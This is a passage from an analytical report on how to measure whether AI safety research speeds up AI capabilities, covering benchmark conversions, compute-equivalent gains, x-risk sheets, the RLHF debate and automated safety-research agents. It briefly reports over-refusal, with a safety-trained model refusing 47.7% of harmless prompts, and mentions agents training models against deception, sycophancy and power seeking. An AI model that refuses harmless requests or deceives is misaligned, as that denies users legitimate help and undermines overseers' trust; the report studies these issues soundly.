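where s·r is negative if the two directions conflict. If they agree, the minimum is zero and s stays as it is, so a safety step that also improves reasoning goes through untouched. Dropping the minimum would remove the reasoning component in both cases. For small steps, the safety part of the training would then neither harm nor improve reasoning on the chosen problems, which is close to what Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend to their most cautious readers. It would be an easy variant to test.

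Sun and colleagues also rank methods by the harmonic mean of safety and capability, which is high only if both are high. Their 14-billion-parameter model scores 82.8, and would have scored 88.8 if the method had also made it ten points more capable with the same safety. This ranking suits a developer looking for a useful and safe model, but it would lead someone trying to avoid capability externalities to choose the wrong methods.

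### What the capability suites leave out

Every ΔC above depends on a small set of tests. Huang and colleagues used 728 questions, all in mathematics and science, and Sun and colleagues added code and general knowledge. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) cites earlier work in which preference training made models worse at translation and reading comprehension, skills that neither suite tests. The 2022 bonus and the near-zero changes in Sun and colleagues' table don't support the survey's definition of the safety tax as a loss that safety training will "inevitably" cause.

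Capability tests also miss refusals of harmless requests, which make a model less useful. Sun and colleagues measured these separately, with harmless prompts that superficially resemble harmful ones. The 7-billion model refused 4.7% of them before the safety training and 47.7% after it, or 22.3% if the team added training data designed to prevent such refusals. The safety scores of the version that refused 47.7% match those in the main results, so the capability change of −0.68 was probably measured on that version.

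Neither suite tests whether the model can work as an agent, although Hendrycks and Mazeika include decision-making over many steps in their definition of general capabilities. Safety training that makes a model check its plans or follow instructions more carefully could plausibly help it finish long tasks, and exam questions would show little of that gain.

Easy tests are a further problem because they leave little room to measure a gain in capabilities. The unmodified 14-billion-parameter model in Sun and colleagues' study already scored 94% on MATH-500, so a method could raise its score by at most six points but could lower it by dozens.

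## Putting capability gains in a common unit

Two points on a benchmark can be a large gain or a small one, depending on the test and on where the model started. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the relation between a model's ability and its score with an S-shaped curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, so a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The slope α is high if the questions are all about equally hard. Solving for C gives

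C = D + (1/α) × ln(score / (1 − score))

On a hypothetical benchmark with a slope of 2, going from 60% to 62% requires 0.04 units of capability, while going from 95% to 97% requires 0.27, more than six times as much. On a benchmark with a slope of 4, both gains would require half as much. So if one safety method adds two points on GSM8K and another adds two points on MMLU, the scores alone don't show which has the larger capability externality.

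Researchers have tried expressing a capability gain as either the extra training compute that would have produced it or the time the field takes to make the same progress.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, used compute to compare techniques that developers apply after a model's main training. The calculation has three measurements and a division:

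1. Measure the score p of a model trained with compute C, without the technique.
2. Measure the score p* of the same model with the technique.
3. Estimate C′, the compute that a model without the technique would need to reach p*.

compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

A gain of 5 means the technique improves performance as much as training with five times the compute would. Both C and C′ should come from models that divide their compute well between model size and training data, since otherwise the larger model is an unfairly weak baseline.

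Davidson and colleagues drew only on published results, looking for cases where a small model with the technique beat a larger one without it. Each case gives a lower bound on the technique's gain. For example, a model with 6 billion parameters that used a "verifier" to choose among 100 attempted answers beat a model with 175 billion parameters on mathematics problems. The larger model had taken 26 times as much compute to train, so the gain was more than 26-fold.

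Interpolation can convert a gain in test scores into an equivalent increase in compute. One study trained a verifier on people's judgements of each reasoning step, whereas earlier verifiers had learned only from whether the final answer was right. This added 8 points on a mathematics test. A model with 200 times the compute scored 20 points higher, so if scores rise evenly with the logarithm of compute, the gain is equivalent to multiplying compute by 200^(8/20), or about 8.

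| Technique | Estimated gain | Where the gain was small |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching a model to use tools such as a calculator | more than 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | about 1 on translation |
| Step-by-step reasoning prompts | about 9 on some mathematics tests | 1.2 to 2 on seven tests in a later estimate |
| Verifier trained on reasoning steps | about 8 on mathematics | only one test |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text | more than 67 on hard mathematics | about 5 on easier tests |
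| Training on human demonstrations and preferences | more than 3,900 at following instructions | about 1 on many language tests |

"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" measures the gain from a post-training technique as the factor by which training compute would have to increase to improve performance by the same amount. Most of the techniques surveyed had gains above 5 and some above 20, although the extra training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. The estimates date from 2023, and developers have already adopted several of the techniques.

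The gain of 3,900 is for the kind of preference training that Bai and colleagues studied. Davidson and colleagues consider it too optimistic because the training optimised the same judgements that the test measured. On TruthfulQA, the same training had a gain of more than 130, as a model with 1.3 billion parameters beat one with 175 billion. Davidson and colleagues said they would leave out safety and alignment benchmarks, but they counted TruthfulQA as a capability test. Ren and colleagues' later finding that it closely tracks capability supports that choice.

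A very large gain often means that extra compute barely helps on the chosen test. Suppose a technique adds 10 points. If ten times the compute would add 20 points, the gain is 10^(10/20), or about 3. If ten times the compute would add only 2 points, the gain for the same improvement is 10^(10/2), or 100,000. This is probably how a log-linear fit produced an estimate of 1.2 million for cleaned data combined with majority voting (submitting the model's most common answer), which Davidson and colleagues themselves doubted. On one reasoning test, a larger model did worse than a smaller one, and their formula gave a meaningless 0.05.

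The choice of models matters as much. Their first estimate for step-by-step prompts used Google's PaLM, whose largest version was trained on too little text for its size. With a different set of models, the gain on most tests fell to between 1.2 and 2. The tests also differed, so undertrained models may explain only part of the fall.

### Time on a trend

Epoch AI publishes a Capabilities Index that applies Ho and colleagues' method to a growing collection of results. The original paper combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, covering less than a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The method can still compare two models that were never scored on the same benchmark, provided other models' scores link their benchmarks.

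The curve determines capability only up to a shift and a change of scale. Epoch AI fixes both by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. Because this choice is arbitrary, a model at 150 can't be called 15% more capable than one at 130. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) explains why such ratios have no meaning for a hidden ability.

Differences do have a meaning, because the best score has risen steadily. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the rise at 14 points a year since September 2024, so one point corresponds to 365/14, or about 26 days. An earlier estimate of 15 points a year made it 24 days. For a compute-equivalent gain g, the matching formula uses the yearly growth r in the training compute of leading models:

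days = 365 × ln(g) / ln(r)

The same page puts r at 5, so a gain of 1.1 is worth about 22 days of compute growth.

| Trend | Rate | Conversion |
|---|---|---|
| Index, since September 2024 | 14 points a year | 26 days per point |
| Index, since April 2024, older estimate | 15 points a year | 24 days per point |
| Index, before April 2024 | 8 points a year | 46 days per point |
| Training compute, since 2020 | 5× a year | 22 days for a gain of 1.1 |
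| Training compute, 90% interval | 4× to 6× a year | 25 to 19 days for a gain of 1.1 |

For the index, the choice of time window matters more than the choice between 14 and 15 points a year. Epoch AI found a pace of only about 8 points a year for the period before April 2024. At that pace, the same finding would have been worth 46 days. The compute rate may change too. Longer training runs have accounted for about a third of compute growth, and Epoch AI expects them to reach a practical limit of about nine months around 2027. Training time has grown by about 1.4× a year, so without that growth r would fall to about 3.6 and a gain of 1.1 would be worth 27 days.

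These two kinds of day measure different things. The index reflects everything developers do, including improving algorithms, while the compute figure counts only compute. According to a 2024 estimate, algorithms become 2.8 times as efficient each year. If so, the combined rate would be 14× a year, and a gain of 1.1 would be worth 13 days of overall progress, or half an index point. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses such a combined measure, called effective compute. According to its documentation, the measure ignores whether a technique works equally well at all scales, and whether it extends what the best models can do or only makes existing abilities cheaper.

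#### From a benchmark score to days

Reporting a capability gain as a single number of days leaves out a lot of uncertainty. In the paper's 2025 estimates, GPT-5 was 0.84 units above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a gap of 20 index points, so one point is about 0.042 units. On the benchmark with slope 2, a method that raises the score from 60% to 62% adds one index point, or 26 days. If the benchmark has 1,000 questions and 10% of the answers flip between right and wrong in the paired test, the 95% interval for the gain runs from less than a day to 52 days.

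The conversion also assumes that improvement on one benchmark reflects general ability. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability predicted and worse on one that requires interpreting images, while Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. A method that only teaches a model to code would look like a month of general progress if researchers converted its coding score alone. Refitting the whole index would require the model's scores on many tests, and the result would still be imprecise. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Claude Opus 4.8 is 155.6 to 159.8 points, a range equal to more than three months of progress.

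Most safety methods are first tested on small models, where gains measured in days on the frontier trend mean little. Llama 3 8B scores 116 on the index, a level the best models passed years ago. Raising its score to 117 doesn't bring the next frontier model 26 days closer unless the method also works on frontier models and their developers don't already use something equivalent.

### What individual innovations were worth

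An ablation removes or replaces one component of a system to find out how much that component contributes. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) used ablations to measure the effect of some of the best-known improvements in language-model training. They trained small Transformers (the design behind nearly all current language models) with about 3.6 million parameters, changing one component at a time and tuning the learning rate for each version. They then compared how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text.

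The last column converts their results with a compute growth rate of 5× a year.

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain | Days of compute growth |
|---|---|---|
| Normalising signals before each block, not after it | 1.87 | 142 |
| AdamW optimiser in place of plain gradient descent | 1.67 | 116 |
| Rotary in place of sinusoidal encoding of word order | 1.44 | 83 |
| SwiGLU in place of GeLU activation function | 1.17 | 36 |
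| RMSNorm in place of layer normalisation | 1.09 | 20 |
| Different learning-rate schedule | under 1.05 | under 11 |

Even famous innovations were mostly worth less than a factor of two, so a new safety method with a 1.1x gain as a side effect would be comparable to a minor but real piece of capabilities research.

These figures are imprecise. Other researchers' estimates for rotary encoding range from 1.1 to 1.7, or 22 to 120 days. The gain from AdamW depends on how carefully one tunes the older method, and recent work suggests that the gap is very small with the right settings. Anyone converting a finding to this unit needs to tune the baseline as much as the new method.

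Gains also overlap. If the individual gains from four of the changes multiplied, adopting all four would have made training 3.55 times as efficient, but the measured gain was 1.33 times. Starting from an LSTM, the type of network that Transformers replaced, the product of the individual gains was 21.7 and the measured gain was 7.9. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to testing a modern car's engine by replacing it with one from a Ford Model T. The car would run worse than a real Model T because the old engine doesn't fit the other parts, so the test would overstate what the modern engine contributed.

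The estimated overlap between the gains depends on the method of comparison. Curves fitted across many model sizes gave the 1.33. Individual training runs, which seem closer to how the team measured the separate changes, gave 2.7, much nearer to 3.55. For the full step from the LSTM, however, individual runs gave 5.9, even further below the product. Both methods suggest some overlap, so adding separately measured gains is likely to overstate the total.

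### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues tried to explain an earlier estimate that algorithms made language-model training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Their ablations accounted for a factor of less than 10, and other innovations in the literature accounted for another factor of less than 10. They suspected that the rest came from innovations whose gains grow with the size of the training run.

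To test this, they trained Transformers and LSTMs of many sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and fitted a curve to the best results:

loss = 1.9 + A × (compute)^(−k)

No model can reduce the loss below 1.9, because text is partly unpredictable. The rest of the loss falls faster for the Transformer as compute grows, with an exponent k of 0.093 against 0.067 for the LSTM. When this removable part was 3.4, the Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM. When it was 2.5, the Transformer was 29 times as efficient, and at the compute levels of 2017 the fitted curves give a factor of about 77.

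If k₁ is the LSTM's exponent, k₂ is the Transformer's, and C is the Transformer's compute budget, the gain is proportional to C^(k₂/k₁ − 1), or C^0.39, so ten times the compute multiplies the gain by 2.4. If C is instead the LSTM's budget, the exponent is 1 − k₁/k₂, or 0.28, and ten times the compute multiplies the gain by only 1.9. Davidson and colleagues had warned that "more compute to match the improvement" and "less compute for the same result" differ when a gain depends on scale.

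Small experiments can greatly understate the gain from a new method. One example is the switch from Kaplan scaling to Chinchilla scaling, two published recipes for dividing compute between model size and training text. Gundlach and colleagues derive a formula for the gain, assuming that developers had followed the Kaplan recipe exactly. The gain is 1.2-fold for a run of 10²⁰ operations, 3.7-fold for 1.3 × 10²², and about 46-fold for 10²⁵. Converted to time at the rate compute grows, this is about six weeks for the smallest run and more than two years for the largest.

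By contrast, the smaller changes to the Transformer had nearly the same effect at every size. The exponents were 0.093 with them and 0.089 without. If these figures are exact, the changes' combined gain would roughly double over a millionfold increase in compute, so their effect is only approximately constant.

Extrapolating to 2023 budgets, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a 3,360-fold total gain over the LSTM. The move to Transformers and the Chinchilla recipe account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. Changing the gap between the two exponents by up to 25% can put the total anywhere from 485 to 35,860, even if the curves still match the experiments at 10¹⁶ operations. Their main point doesn't depend on the exact total, since the gain from the Transformer clearly grew within the range they tested.

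The baseline also affects the result. Suppose developers train ever larger Transformers that use mixture of experts, a design that activates only part of the network for each token. Their efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, but they are always about twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer. The sensible baseline for a capability externality is what leading developers already do, which outsiders often don't know.

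So a small measured gain in models like the ones Chen and colleagues' agents trained is weak evidence that the gain would be small in a frontier model. Some techniques might even reduce performance at small scale and raise it at large scale. Testing a method at several model sizes would help, because a gain that grows with size is a reason for more caution.

### Ceilings and floors

All of these conversions depend on a test that can still register an improvement. Near the top of a benchmark, a small error in the score becomes a large error in days. For example, a method might raise the score on the benchmark with slope 2 from 95% to 97% on 1,000 questions, with 30 answers becoming right and 10 becoming wrong. That gain converts to about 165 days, with a 95% interval from 54 to 333. If the answer key contains mistakes, the highest achievable score may be below 100%, and the curve then gives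 the wrong distance between the model's score and the maximum.

Tests that are too hard cause the opposite problem. GPT-2 was far more capable than its predecessor, but both would score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. Ho and colleagues also suspect that their method overestimates the difficulty of new benchmarks, because few models have scored well on them yet. Hard tests can also become easy quickly. In 2025, the most difficult part of FrontierMath, Tier 4, was well beyond the best models. QbitAI (2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that by September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected version and Epoch AI had declared the tier saturated.

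Time horizons offer a more intuitive unit than index points. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) points out that Epoch AI's index has to give up such an interpretable unit to combine many benchmarks. Ho and colleagues nevertheless found that the two are closely related, with the index explaining 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. By their formula, each additional index point corresponds to a time horizon about 17% longer.

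Time horizons also have a ceiling. METR, which developed the measure, wrote in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had already reached that limit. If a safety method lengthened such a model's horizon from 20 hours to 24, METR could not reliably detect the difference with those tasks.

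## Effects that the original experiment cannot show

Index points, compute-equivalent gains and time horizons measure gains in models that researchers have already tested. A safety method can speed up capabilities research without making the tested model more capable, because other people can reuse the idea, code or data for other purposes.

### How safety work spills over

Adversarial training is a well-documented example of an idea that moved from safety to capabilities. A 2017 paper, *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used it to protect image classifiers against tiny, deliberately chosen changes to a picture. During training, an algorithm alters each picture as harmfully as it can within a fixed limit, and the classifier learns from the altered pictures. For a picture x with label y, a change δ no larger than ε, and model parameters θ, the researchers minimise

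average over all pictures of [ the largest loss(θ, x + δ, y) that any allowed δ can cause ]

An adversarially trained classifier makes more mistakes on ordinary images and takes considerably more computation to train, so a paired test would show a safety tax. However, Hendrycks and Mazeika note that later researchers found adversarial training can improve the overall performance of pretrained language models. The original experiment could not have shown this because it involved no language models.

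Code can spread in the same way. *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, a paper by Hendrycks, Mazeika and others, introduced 25 text adventure games that record whether an agent behaves morally. To run its experiments in a reasonable time, the team modified Transformers, Hugging Face's popular software library, to generate text with the language model GPT-2 more efficiently. The faster code is useful to anyone who runs language models, regardless of the paper's results.

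*HarmBench* (2024) anticipates a similar reuse of red-teaming tools, which automatically search for prompts that break a model's safeguards. A developer could instead use such a tool to search for mistakes on ordinary tasks. Fixing those mistakes would make AI systems more reliable, which would strengthen the economic case for letting them act on their own.

Other laboratories can also train models on data published for safety research. For example, a team might publish 10,000 difficult science questions with checked answers to study how people can supervise models that know more than they do. Another laboratory could then reward a model for answering them correctly, which could make it better at science. But training on a published benchmark can raise a model's score on it without improving anything else, so a higher score alone doesn't prove that the model's general capabilities have grown.

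There is less agreement about interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. In an online debate among safety researchers, one participant could not name a leading model that had become more accurate because of interpretability. Another cited a language-model architecture from December 2022 as an early sign that such research might inspire better designs.

### The x-risk sheet

Hendrycks and Mazeika designed the x-risk (existential risk) sheet, a questionnaire that researchers can fill in and attach to a safety paper. It is the main structured alternative to a numerical score. Of its 15 questions, the first eight concern the work's long-term effect on advanced AI, the next six concern the safety-capabilities balance, and the last invites clarifications.

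| Question | What the researchers do | Why it is on the sheet |
|---|---|---|
| 9. Overview | Explain how the work improves safety more than general capabilities | Gives them a place to argue that externalities are small and to say what would change their minds |
| 10. Red teaming | Describe a way in which the work hastens general capabilities or existential risks | Makes them look for drawbacks in their own work |
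| 11. General tasks | Tick if the work advances tasks that capabilities researchers usually study | A tick suggests clear externalities |
| 12. General goals | Tick if the work helps research towards any of a long list of goals, such as efficiency, reasoning, planning or helpfulness | A tick suggests clear externalities |
| 13. Correlation with general aptitude | Tick if general cognitive ability or education strongly predicts the skill in people | Humans are the general intelligences that already exist |
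| 14. Safety via capabilities | Tick if safety improves along with, or because of, other capabilities | A tick suggests relatively high externalities |

Hendrycks and Mazeika warn that no single answer is decisive. Question 13 resembles a capabilities correlation with people instead of models, and analogies with people did not reliably predict Ren and colleagues' results on robustness.

Hendrycks and Mazeika completed the sheet for five existing papers as examples, including the one on adversarial training. Under question 9, they argue that the method improves the balance because it reduces accuracy on ordinary pictures while addressing a real security problem. Under question 10, they mention the later gains in language models, but they leave boxes 11 to 14 empty. They say the gains were a one-off with limited potential for more, and were "not part of this work".

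That last reason would exclude nearly every spillover, since spillovers by definition happen in someone else's work. Two other sheets have similar gaps. For the Jiminy Cricket paper, they acknowledge that the faster code contributes to capabilities research, but they leave box 12 empty because other tools already offered similar speedups. For a paper on anomaly detection, they note that the work could feed into active learning, in which a model helps choose its own training examples, but they leave box 12 empty because there had been little crossover so far. So in three of the five sheets, the written answers describe a route to greater capabilities that a reader who only counted ticks would miss, which makes the answer to question 10 the more useful part of the sheet.

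Hendrycks and Mazeika filled in the adversarial-training example about five years after the original paper appeared, when they already knew about the language-model results. The original researchers could at best have guessed at those results. Researchers also have an interest in a sheet that shows no capability externalities, and those who work on images may not know what language-model developers need.

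### Who has used the sheet

At least four later papers include a completed x-risk sheet, but the answers vary in quality, and none of the three described here includes a measurement. In *Representation Engineering* (2023), a paper on reading and steering a model's internal states, the whole answer to question 9 is that the work "mainly improves transparency and control", which describes the benefit but does not compare it with any gain in capabilities. In *A Multi-Level Framework for the AI Alignment Problem* (2023), a conceptual paper, the answer is that the framework encourages people to consider safety before improving capabilities. In the fuller HarmBench answer, the team argues that its focus on harmful tasks will favour tools that make models robust, and judges that this outweighs the possible reuse on ordinary tasks.

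The most candid of the four is in *The Expertise Problem* (2022), which concerns learning from specialised human feedback. The paper says that better reward modelling, meaning better prediction of what people will approve of, may bring further capability gains and so hasten existential risk. It also says that the work doesn't directly advance capabilities on any applied task. A score based only on the paper's own experiments would have missed those possible gains.

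Hendrycks and Mazeika are co-authors of both *HarmBench* and *Representation Engineering*, so two of the four sheets are weak evidence that the idea has spread beyond its inventors. Researchers also had a financial incentive to do this kind of analysis. The organisers of the *NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop 2022* offered $50,000, half of their total prize money, to researchers who adequately explained how their work related to existential risk, whether or not they used a sheet.

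Nobody seems to have counted how many papers include a sheet, or tested whether two people would fill one in the same way. A test of agreement would be cheap. Two researchers could independently complete questions 11 to 14 for the same hundred papers and compare their ticks. They would need to correct for chance, because most boxes will be empty. If each ticks 10% of the boxes at random, they will agree on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82% of them. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, removes this effect:

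kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If 82% agreement is expected by chance, 85% agreement would give a kappa of only 0.17 (0.03/0.18), where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

Critics doubt that researchers would take the sheet seriously. One compared it to the safety forms that psychology students fill in before running a study, which most bend to fit what they already planned. ThomasW, a forum user who works for Hendrycks, agrees that people will exploit questionnaires but thinks vague blog posts and personal influence are easier to exploit. With a sheet, researchers have to commit to one explanation for every audience. If their paper is mainly about capabilities, they have to admit it or make an argument that others can attack. The standard form also stops them from discussing only the points that suit them.

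This defence depends on somebody checking the answers. ThomasW hopes funders and reviewers would do so, and suggests requiring sheets only for papers that claim to be about AI safety or seek safety funding. The sheet seems useful as a prompt for reviewers, but it is untested as a measurement.

### Following the citations

Citations could show how later papers used an idea. If capabilities papers often build on a safety paper, it probably had an externality, regardless of the results on its sheet.

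No published study seems to trace capabilities papers back to safety papers in this way. The closest is *The Impact of Responsible AI Research on Innovation and Development* (2024), which follows papers on responsible AI from 2015 to 2022 into patents and code repositories. The researchers acknowledge that their method doesn't capture why someone cited a paper. An inventor may cite work on fairness because the invention uses its algorithm, or only to mention a known problem. The study's method of matching titles to patent references also misses some links.

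*Benchmark of Benchmarks* (2026) reports that papers on the safety of language models influence more than four scientific fields on average, and takes this as a sign that safety research is important. The figure would also fit a large capability externality, but it can't show whether there is one, because most readers in other fields aren't building language models. *AI safety* (Juric, Sandic and Brcic, 2020) found a significant increase in safety research from 2015 onwards, but that measures the growth of the field, not its influence on capabilities.

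A more direct study could begin with techniques known to have improved language models, such as the ones Gundlach and colleagues tested. Researchers would read the paper behind each technique and record whether the paper uses a method, code or a dataset from safety research, or only mentions such research. The study would still miss ideas that laboratories adopt without publishing, and it couldn't show whether someone else would soon have found the same technique.

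### What it means to find something early

A capability gain matters less if capabilities researchers would have found it next month than if they would have missed it for years. As a simple model, suppose a safety paper contains an improvement worth d days of progress at the frontier, and somebody else would have found it L months later. For those L months, the field is d days ahead of where it would have been, and then the lead disappears.

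The lead can outlast those months if progress feeds on itself, for example because better models help with research or attract more investment. Let c be the rate at which a lead grows each month through this feedback. After L months, the lead has grown from d to d × e^(cL). Subtracting the d days that the later discovery would have brought anyway gives

lasting lead = d × (e^(cL) − 1)

Without feedback, c and the lasting lead are both zero. The table uses 22 days of compute growth, which corresponds to a compute-equivalent gain of 1.1. The values of c and L are invented.

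| Growth of the lead per month | Found 3 months early | 6 months early | 24 months early |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 days | 0 days | 0 days |
| 1% | 0.7 days | 1.4 days | 6 days |
| 5% | 3.6 days | 7.7 days | 51 days |
| 10% | 7.7 days | 18 days | 221 days |

The same technical gain could therefore be harmless or serious, depending on two numbers that are hard to estimate and that no benchmark measures. L is probably short for an idea that many laboratories are already close to, and Hendrycks and Mazeika in effect set it near zero when they discounted the faster Jiminy Cricket code. L could be much longer for an unusual idea in a neglected area. The model also leaves out findings that lead to others. If ten later improvements depend on one finding, all ten might arrive early, and d should include their combined value.

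### Should safety researchers avoid externalities?

Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that safety researchers should avoid capability externalities because capabilities research is "obviously not neglected", so a safety researcher who works on it adds little that others wouldn't. Some researchers say they need more capable models to study long-term safety problems. Hendrycks and Mazeika answer that many important problems don't require them, and that safety researchers can wait for the rest of the field to produce them. They also strongly doubt that a well-intentioned group could keep a reliable lead by racing ahead.

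Hendrycks and a co-author assessed externalities area by area in a forum post to show that the advice is practical. They expect that making models averse to seeking power will reduce general capabilities by default, because it limits a model's options. They consider externalities easy to avoid in honesty research, although a method for detecting lies might uncover hidden knowledge that developers could use. They also expect few externalities from teaching models moral principles, unless researchers model people's preferences about tasks. They give reasons for these judgements but don't test them against measurements.

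Critics in the online debate objected that the rule would cost far more safety than it gained in time. Avoiding all externalities would mean giving up work on reliability and on learning from human feedback, which they regard as realistic approaches to safety, in return for small delays. One of them proposed valuing research as

value = safety progress − X × acceleration of capabilities

where X is the amount of safety progress that would make up for one unit of acceleration. Compare a project that brings 1 unit of safety and no acceleration with one that takes the same effort and brings 10 units of safety and 1 of acceleration. The second is better whenever 10 − X is greater than 1, so whenever X is below 9. Under the strict rule, a researcher would always choose the first.

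The same critic roughly estimated that if 10% of AI researchers worked on safety and none of them worried about externalities, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1%, or under four days a year. Adding 10% more people to capabilities research would speed up progress by perhaps 3%, because researchers get in each other's way and computing power matters more than ideas. Safety researchers would add less because they aren't trying to speed up progress. The critic called this an argument from general principles, to be checked against the facts of each case.

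Others doubted that safety researchers are average contributors, arguing that people who think hard about advanced AI have produced some of the field's most valuable ideas. The critic replied that clever ideas have mattered less than money spent on larger models. In the critic's view, safety-minded people accelerated AI mainly through OpenAI's training of GPT-3, a deliberate attempt to advance capabilities and not a side effect of safety work.

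Defenders of the strict rule accept that the balance between safety and capabilities is what ultimately matters. They think it is a poor guide for daily decisions, because researchers who estimate X for their own projects have a strong incentive to choose a convenient number. This is a good reason to distrust case-by-case estimates, but the strict rule needs estimates too. Somebody has to decide whether a project has externalities, and the same incentives apply. The rule is easiest to enforce for effects that a paired test can detect, and hardest for spillovers that nobody can foresee.

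The two sides also mean different things by "capability". Unreliable or dishonest systems are hard to sell, so a critic who counts commercial value sees externalities in nearly all practical safety work. Defenders of the rule count only general abilities, such as reasoning and planning. They admit that safety makes products more attractive but consider this effect very small compared with that of direct work on capabilities. They add that talking about AI risk may also attract investment, and they don't see that as a reason to stop talking about it.

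The commercial effect could still be harmful if AI systems fail abruptly. For example, a house-cleaning robot that occasionally injures a child has no market. If safety research removes such visible faults but not a rarer, catastrophic one, companies may deploy a dangerous system they would otherwise have held back. If failures instead become milder gradually as safety improves, the same research reduces the harm at every stage. Whether the externality is harmful or beneficial therefore depends on how AI systems fail, which is unknown for systems more capable than today's.

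### The case of RLHF

Both sides cite reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) more than any other example. Safety researchers did much of the early work on it, and it became a standard part of commercial chatbots. Bai and colleagues' alignment bonus shows that RLHF can raise test scores, but the dispute is mostly about what happened outside the laboratory after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

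In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) stands by his own work on RLHF between 2017 and 2020 and finds the arguments that its overall effect was negative unpersuasive. But he writes that RLHF research is not automatically beneficial and that people should not treat progress on it as progress on alignment.

The comments under *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* contain the most concrete disagreement. One critic estimated that ChatGPT alone had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in capabilities research, because it set off a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation. One reply was that ChatGPT had this effect because the public underestimated what language models could do, and that the public would soon have caught up anyway, probably with GPT-4.

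GPT-4 came out in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT. In the model above, L would be under four months, and the lasting effect would be small unless the feedback was strong. A race between large companies could make it strong, since money committed to data centres and staff stays committed when a rival product appears. The reply also depends on GPT-4 impressing the public without safety research, but OpenAI used RLHF on GPT-4 too.

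The counterfactual depends on whether developers could have built a good chatbot without RLHF. Some argue that supervised learning, in which a model imitates good example conversations, would have worked nearly as well. They add that as RLHF became more important to products, it also became more certain that somebody would develop it. A critic in the comments under *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* disagreed, arguing that RLHF lets developers train for a wider range of goals and that writing enough good example conversations would have been much harder. The critic also argued that supervised learning would have given developers less control over controversial answers, which had been the biggest problem with earlier chatbots.

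The same critic raised a difficulty with any estimate of L. John Schulman, whose team at OpenAI built ChatGPT, had safety motivations and had written *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) with Hendrycks and others. His team's work is therefore weak evidence that the field would have found RLHF without safety researchers. If the people who would have made the discovery later were also working on safety, we can infer little from them about when capabilities researchers would have made it.

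The chatbot's release, rather than the research behind it, may have caused some of the acceleration. In the online debate, one participant argued that Anthropic had trained a very similar assistant earlier and used it for research without attracting public attention. If so, RLHF could have produced the same technical results with a much smaller externality, and the people who decided how to release the chatbot were responsible for much of the difference. An x-risk sheet for the early research would still have provided a warning, because question 12 lists both "helpfulness" and "executing clear instructions" as general goals.

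## Whether automated findings could be scored fast enough for triage

Researchers have argued for years about the side effects of a single technique, RLHF. AI agents can now propose and test more than a hundred techniques in two days, too many for anyone to study each one for that long. Triage would use a quick score to pick out the findings most likely to advance general capabilities, so that people could review those first or keep them private until someone has checked them. This only helps if scoring takes much less effort than the review it replaces and misses few of the findings that matter.

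### What automated researchers produce

Across all their runs, Chen and colleagues collected 1,601 methods, each with its own short paper. In a typical run, an agent produced a scored method about every 1.6 hours and cost about $6.40 per method, excluding GPU costs. The same amount would pay for about two and a half minutes of a human reviewer's time at $150 an hour.

For all ten faults, the agents' top-scoring method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents hadn't seen, and the selected methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. The team also collected 30 ideas, covering seven of the faults, from 28 people with at least a year of AI safety experience. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect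 score, while the human researchers closed 20%. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores.

In an early experiment on a much stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. It tested over 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used about 2,400 examples and brought the model to 65% on a safety audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training.

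Most of this output consists of methods for further training, and the methods for any one fault are very similar. For sycophancy, 98% of them trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes a similar agent that retrains models to reduce sycophancy, political bias and jailbreaks. The agents in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) work on a less routine problem, how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. A solution might also help developers train models on tasks where people can't supply good answers, so its capability externality could be larger than that of a fix for sycophancy.

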